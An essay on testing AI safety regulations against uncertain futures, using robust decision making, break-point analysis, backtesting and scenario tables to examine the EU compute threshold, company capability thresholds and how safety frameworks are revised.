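The EU's compute threshold assumes that dangerous models take more than 10^25 operations to train. Better algorithms could make that assumption false, and a model below the threshold that rivals the leading ones would be a good sign that this is happening. DeepSeek V3 met that description less than five months after the AI Act entered into force. The EU can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, but it can hedge by building up the capacity to test smaller models.

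Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to test a plan in many more futures. According to *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, analysts propose a strategy, identify clusters of futures in which it does badly, and weigh the trade-offs in protecting against them. They then use the results to improve the strategy and test it again.

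An early study by Lempert and a colleague compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they selected 1,611 combinations of values that fitted the record from 1950 to 2000 but gave very different emissions for the middle of this century. They treated each combination as a possible future and calculated each policy's regret, or how much worse it did than the best policy for that future. Using taxes and subsidies together kept regret low across a wide range of futures.

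Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, plan a sequence of policies. Every policy has a tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objectives, and a sell-by date, which is when those conditions arrive in a particular future. Their method has eight steps:

1. Describe the situation and define success.
2. Compare success with what would happen in various futures under current policy.
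3. List possible actions.
4. Estimate each action's sell-by date, and discard ineffective actions.
5. Assemble the remaining actions into sequences, or pathways.
6. Choose a few preferred pathways.
7. Add contingency actions, with signposts to monitor and the values that would trigger each action.
8. Write a plan that says what to do now and what can wait.

They tried this on the fresh water supply and flood defences of the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. The existing plan looked adequate for about 30 years, and improvements could add about ten more. After that, the Dutch might raise the water level of a large lake, which would store more water for droughts and let the lake drain into the sea without pumps. Choosing pumps first could make the extra storage harder to justify later. The planners needed only a rough estimate of when the existing plan would stop being adequate to see that the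 order of decisions mattered.

A compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. In the earlier example of a capability that takes ten times the threshold's computation, models below the threshold could reach that capability in about 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and in just over one year if it grows ninefold every year. The Commission can start preparing a replacement now without knowing which rate is right.

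### First uses in AI policy

Mengesha and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that governments had not yet seriously applied this kind of planning to AI. For their own pilot, they chose scenarios by combining three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gave eight combinations for each type of threat. They did this to avoid choosing only familiar dangers. They note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the government's list of needs.

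They then asked whether a government's priorities would depend on its attitude to risk. Under most of the decision rules they tried, the same measures ranked highest, including mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a full study confirmed this, governments could start preparing before they agreed on how likely each danger was. But when the researchers counted only measures that would decide the outcome of a crisis, containing models already in use ranked first.

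In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies robust decision making to company frameworks. The frameworks have clear internal triggers but lack signposts outside the company and agreed responses to a crisis that spreads. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in given scenarios. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

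### Finding the break point

A break point is the value of an assumption at which a rule stops working as intended. An analyst finds it by changing only that assumption until the rule fails, then reports the margin between the break point and the expected value.

The hypothetical developer with a sixfold buffer needs nine months to test its models and install safeguards. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the developer has a lead time of 9.8 months, which leaves 24 days to spare. If it grows 81-fold a year, the danger arrives about four months before the safeguards. The table shows how much each of the other assumptions can change.

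| Assumption | Planned value | Break point at ninefold growth | Break point at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 6-fold | 5.2-fold | 27-fold |
| Time between tests | 6 months | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Time to install safeguards | 3 months | 3.8 months | None: the tests alone come too late |

The policy tolerates growth of up to 10.9-fold a year, compared with an expected ninefold. Because growth compounds, the margin is easier to judge as a difference in speed. Dividing ln 10.9 by ln 9 gives 1.09, so the policy fails if progress is about 9 percent faster than expected. METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled.

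Changing one assumption at a time can also make a rule look safer than it is. The policy would still work if progress were 5 percent faster or if installing safeguards were delayed by two weeks, but it would fail if both happened.

A small version of robust decision making deals with such combinations. For example, there are 16 possible futures if effective compute grows 4-, 9-, 27- or 81-fold a year, safeguards take three or seven months, and testers either bring out all of a model's ability or miss as much as a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute would add.

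| Policy | Futures in which safeguards are ready in time |
|---|---|
| Sixfold buffer, tests every six months | 4 of 16 |
| Sixfold buffer, tests every three months | 7 of 16 |
| Twelvefold buffer, tests every six months | 8 of 16 |
| Sixfold buffer, tests every six months, safeguards built in advance | 10 of 16 |
| Sixfold buffer, tests every three months, safeguards built in advance | 16 of 16 |

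The original policy fails in all eight futures with growth of 27-fold or more. Building the safeguards in advance helps more than doubling the buffer, because their construction time no longer matters. A single large training run could still cause every policy in the table to fail. The failure counts aren't probabilities. An analyst could make the original policy look much better by adding ten slow-growth futures, without learning anything about AI.

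Many rules contain no numbers, but an analyst can still test them by imagining increasingly capable models until the rules give no clear answer. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) did this with the public policies of five Australian universities. For each of five activities, such as assessment, it considered three levels of AI autonomy: helping a person, doing a task the person had delegated, and acting largely alone. The universities' documents gave an accountable way to decide 16 of 25 cases at the first level, four at the second and none at the third. In 50 of the 75 cases, the documents named someone responsible but not the criteria or process that person should use.

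Poudyal coded all the cases alone, so another researcher might get different counts. Still, the same test would suit a company policy that names a safety officer but doesn't specify what evidence should lead that officer to stop a launch.

### Four rules in four futures

The next table tests four real kinds of rule against four futures: progress speeds up, capabilities stop improving, developers get the same capabilities from much less computation, or developers keep their strongest models for internal use. Each cell describes how the rule would fail and who would notice.

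| Rule | Faster progress | Plateau | Much less computation | Strong models kept internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Does not act on capable models below it; few notice | Acts too often; companies notice | Does not act; few notice | Mostly does not act before release; only staff notice |
| Company capability threshold | Acts too late; testers notice, if their tests are informative | Acts too often if precautions never end; users notice | Does not act at companies without a policy; few notice before release | Acts too late if tests wait for release; only staff notice |
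| Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports | Act too late; readers notice at the next report | Come too often; readers notice the repetition | Do not cover other developers; few notice | Act too late; outsiders notice months afterwards |
| EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | Act too late; anyone can see the date | Act on time | Act on time for the listed uses | Do not act unless the model has a listed use; only staff notice |

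When progress speeds up, the dated duty visibly fails, which gives lawmakers a chance to bring the date forward. The compute threshold can fail in the same future despite an excellent compliance record. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations might notify the Commission on time, while the dangerous model is a smaller one that nobody had to report.

A plateau in capabilities would cause milder problems. As computation got cheaper, more companies would cross the EU's threshold each year with models no more dangerous than today's. But a plateau would also help testers, because a nine-month laboratory trial would finish while people were still using the model it tested. A company could then find out whether its precautions were necessary and drop them if they weren't.

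If capable models became much cheaper to train, company safety policies would fail because new developers may not have them. Regular public tests of the best models below the EU's threshold would reveal this failure and help the Commission decide which models to designate.

When companies keep strong models internal, outsiders can't run even a well-designed public test on them. The rule then depends on staff willing to report a problem, or on evaluators inside the company.

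People affected by a rule that triggers too often have a reason to complain, but a rule that never triggers leaves no record. Mengesha makes the related point that when triggers are badly set, false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up undetected. Reviewers will therefore tend to hear more about false alarms unless they deliberately check for missed dangers.

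### When the danger does not arrive

Preparing for a danger that never comes has downsides. Filters against biological weapons can block legitimate researchers, engineers can't work on other safety problems while they build safeguards, and a delayed model might have been useful to doctors or teachers in the meantime.

Regret is a useful way to compare these costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can build safeguards in advance for $100 million. If it waits and the danger arrives, it must still pay for them and pause for seven months, losing $200 million a month. The regret from building early is $100 million if the danger never arrives, and the regret from waiting is $1.4 billion if it does. A company that wanted to limit its largest regret would build early.

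That choice ignores probability. On average, waiting costs less if the danger has less than a 6.7 percent chance of arriving ($100 million divided by $1.5 billion). A company that made every decision by minimizing its largest possible regret would spend heavily on unlikely dangers. But if failure would harm the public as well as delay the company, early preparation is worthwhile at a much lower probability.

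A government can also prepare for the right kind of danger and still get the details wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the government's plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

Hedges are less wasteful when they are useful in several possible futures. Better security for model weights, for example, protects a company's trade secrets even if its models turn out to be harmless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the US government should avoid strategic disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes.

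### Backtesting

Backtesting means working out what a rule would have done in the past with only the information available then. Suppose that in March 2025 a developer had decided to start building safeguards when a model's time horizon passed two hours, and to have them ready by the time it reached eight hours. METR had just published a doubling time of about seven months, so the developer would have expected to have about 14 months to build them.

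A developer that took Claude Opus 4.5 as its signal to start building protections would have had only two and a half months before Claude Opus 4.6 passed a time horizon of eight hours on METR's central estimate. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took at least seven months to build. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but the backtest still suggests that the developer should have started earlier.

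Hindsight makes backtests unreliable, because an analyst who knows that progress sped up can easily invent a rule that would have worked. One protection is to settle the rule, the data and the scoring method before looking at the results, as Poudyal did with the universities' documents, the scenarios and the criteria.

We can't learn much about the companies' forecasting skill from their precautionary decisions of 2025. Suppose a skilled forecaster gets the date of an event roughly right 80 percent of the time, and a guesser 50 percent of the time. The skilled forecaster is about four times as likely as the guesser to get three dates in a row right (0.8³ / 0.5³ = 4.1). But a company can declare a threshold reached when it can't rule the danger out, and it has some control over when to do so. If that raises the guesser's success rate to 70 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5.

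Even 1.5 is too high if the three decisions aren't independent. The leading companies test similar models in similar ways and watch each other's announcements. If their decisions count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is only 1.14.

When no attack happens, the public also can't tell whether safeguards prevented one or nobody was going to attempt one. Waiting for a longer record may not help because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, developers may release only a few more generations of models before one is dangerous.

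Forecasts about intermediate events are easier to score. A company could predict how its next model will do on a particular test, how long a safeguard will take to build, or how many models will pass a compute threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that skill at short, well-defined questions doesn't guarantee skill at long, vague ones. But a company that repeatedly misjudges how long its safeguards take to build should at least stop relying on a 24-day margin.

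The planning methods are also hard to test. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that watching one plan for years doesn't help without a rival plan to compare it with.

### Building revision into a rule

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that rules for new technologies include, by default, a process for learning and updating. There are several ways to do this, and each depends on its own forecasts.

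A rule can include declared forecasts and the dates on which they will be scored. For example, a company might give a 30 percent chance that one of its models will reach the next threshold by the end of 2027. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The company would score 0.49 if the model reached the threshold and 0.09 if it didn't. Someone other than the company should judge the outcome, since the company could otherwise improve its score by reinterpreting the threshold.

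Forecasts can also change what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, which became a target for the whole industry. A safety forecast might instead help prevent what it predicts. If a company predicts danger within a year and slows down in response, its forecast will score badly even though it served its purpose. The company should therefore make separate forecasts for continuing as planned and for slowing down.

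Automatic adjustment avoids waiting for officials to decide. If the EU's threshold had fallen by a factor of three each year from August 2024 to allow for better algorithms, it would have been about 6.4 × 10^24 operations when DeepSeek released V3 that December, still nearly twice what V3 used. By December 2026, it would have fallen to about 7.7 × 10^23. If capabilities had stopped improving in the meantime, the lower threshold would have covered many harmless models. So the formula also contains a forecast, and legislators need a way to correct it.

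Using several triggers makes a rule less dependent on one measurement. If three independent triggers each miss a dangerous model 30 percent of the time, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But if each also gives a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models, at least one will do so for 27 percent of them. Requiring two of the three to fire cuts false alarms to 2.8 percent but raises the share of dangerous models missed to 22 percent. Legislators could let any single trigger start a closer inspection and require two before imposing costly duties.

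The triggers also need to be independent. Three biology tests that all measure textbook knowledge, for example, would tend to fail together. A compute threshold, a capability test and a duty to report serious incidents would be a better combination, because a model that doesn't trigger one can still trigger another.

Warning signs can prompt a review before a rule has clearly failed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two that should make planners reconsider slow timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If "several weeks" means at least 80 hours of work, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to that length in about five and a half months at METR's latest rate, around May 2027. Real projects are messier than most of METR's tasks, so AI systems could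 take longer to be able to complete them.

Automated research is harder to monitor because companies hold the data. Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be unambiguous and not the result of an attempt to mislead, so outside evaluators would have to check the companies' figures. Mengesha says monitoring needs steady funding, or it turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Officials can hold a review and change nothing, but they would have to explain why if they had to publish a decision by a deadline.

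Expiry clauses end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for safety audits. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer held. The company could then no longer cite an outdated audit.

Expiry is riskier for a law. If legislators can't agree on a renewal, the public loses protection even if the danger has grown. Letting an exemption expire instead would give developers who wanted to keep it a reason to press for a review. For example, the EU could exempt models below its compute threshold for two years at a time, renewing the exemption only if the Commission confirmed that these models still didn't need the extra duties. But officials might renew it without much thought, and if they missed the deadline, many small companies would suddenly face duties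 meant for large ones.

### Telling a revision from a retreat

Rules about AI will need revising, and three questions help distinguish a justified revision from a retreat. Had the rule's authors already stated the assumption they now say was wrong? Did the evidence against it appear before the rule was about to become burdensome? Does the new rule still serve the original purpose?

| Revision | Was the assumption stated earlier? | Did the evidence come before the need? | Does the rule keep its purpose? |
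|---|---|---|---|
| EU's delay of high-risk duties, July 2026 | Implied by the timetable | Yes: the Commission proposed the delay nine months before the duties were due | Yes, after a wait |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | No: the main explanation came with the change | Doubtful: eight days before Anthropic announced ASL-3 | Partly: it still covers most outside attackers |
| Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, February 2026 | Partly, in a footnote | Partly: governments had been slow for years, but a hard decision was close | Mostly as a recommendation to the industry |
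| Anthropic's reworded higher biological threshold, May 2026 | No | No: a model arguably met the old wording first | Largely: the new wording describes a clearer danger |

The EU's delay does best, though it wasn't good planning. Anthropic's reworded biological threshold came at a suspicious time, but it describes a dangerous model better than the old wording did, so one bad answer shouldn't be enough to reject a revision. Anthropic would have raised much less suspicion by making the same change a year earlier.

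The question about timing is also the hardest to apply fairly. Companies learn most about a safeguard when they try to build it, which is often just before they need it, so an honest company may discover a mistake in its rule when changing it looks suspicious. It can answer that suspicion by keeping the old rule for the model it is currently assessing and applying the new one only to later models. If the old rule is unworkable, an outside reviewer could confirm that.

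Companies could also exploit the questions. A company that listed 50 assumptions in its policy would have an excuse for almost any change, so companies should say in advance what evidence would show each assumption to be wrong and how they would respond. Almost any change is also consistent with a purpose as vague as "reducing risk". A useful purpose names who or what the rule is supposed to stop, such as a criminal group stealing model weights.

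People can ask these questions only about changes they have noticed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks. The companies' own accounts failed to fully identify 64 percent of the material changes and omitted 30 percent entirely. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The accounts failed to fully identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

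Zhu used an AI model for the first round of coding and had no second human coder, so the exact percentages may be off. The study also doesn't show how many of the weakenings were justified. A company might have dropped a useless test to make room for a better one.

California law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, but Zhu points out that a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. Since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision, which shows every change but leaves readers to work out which ones matter.
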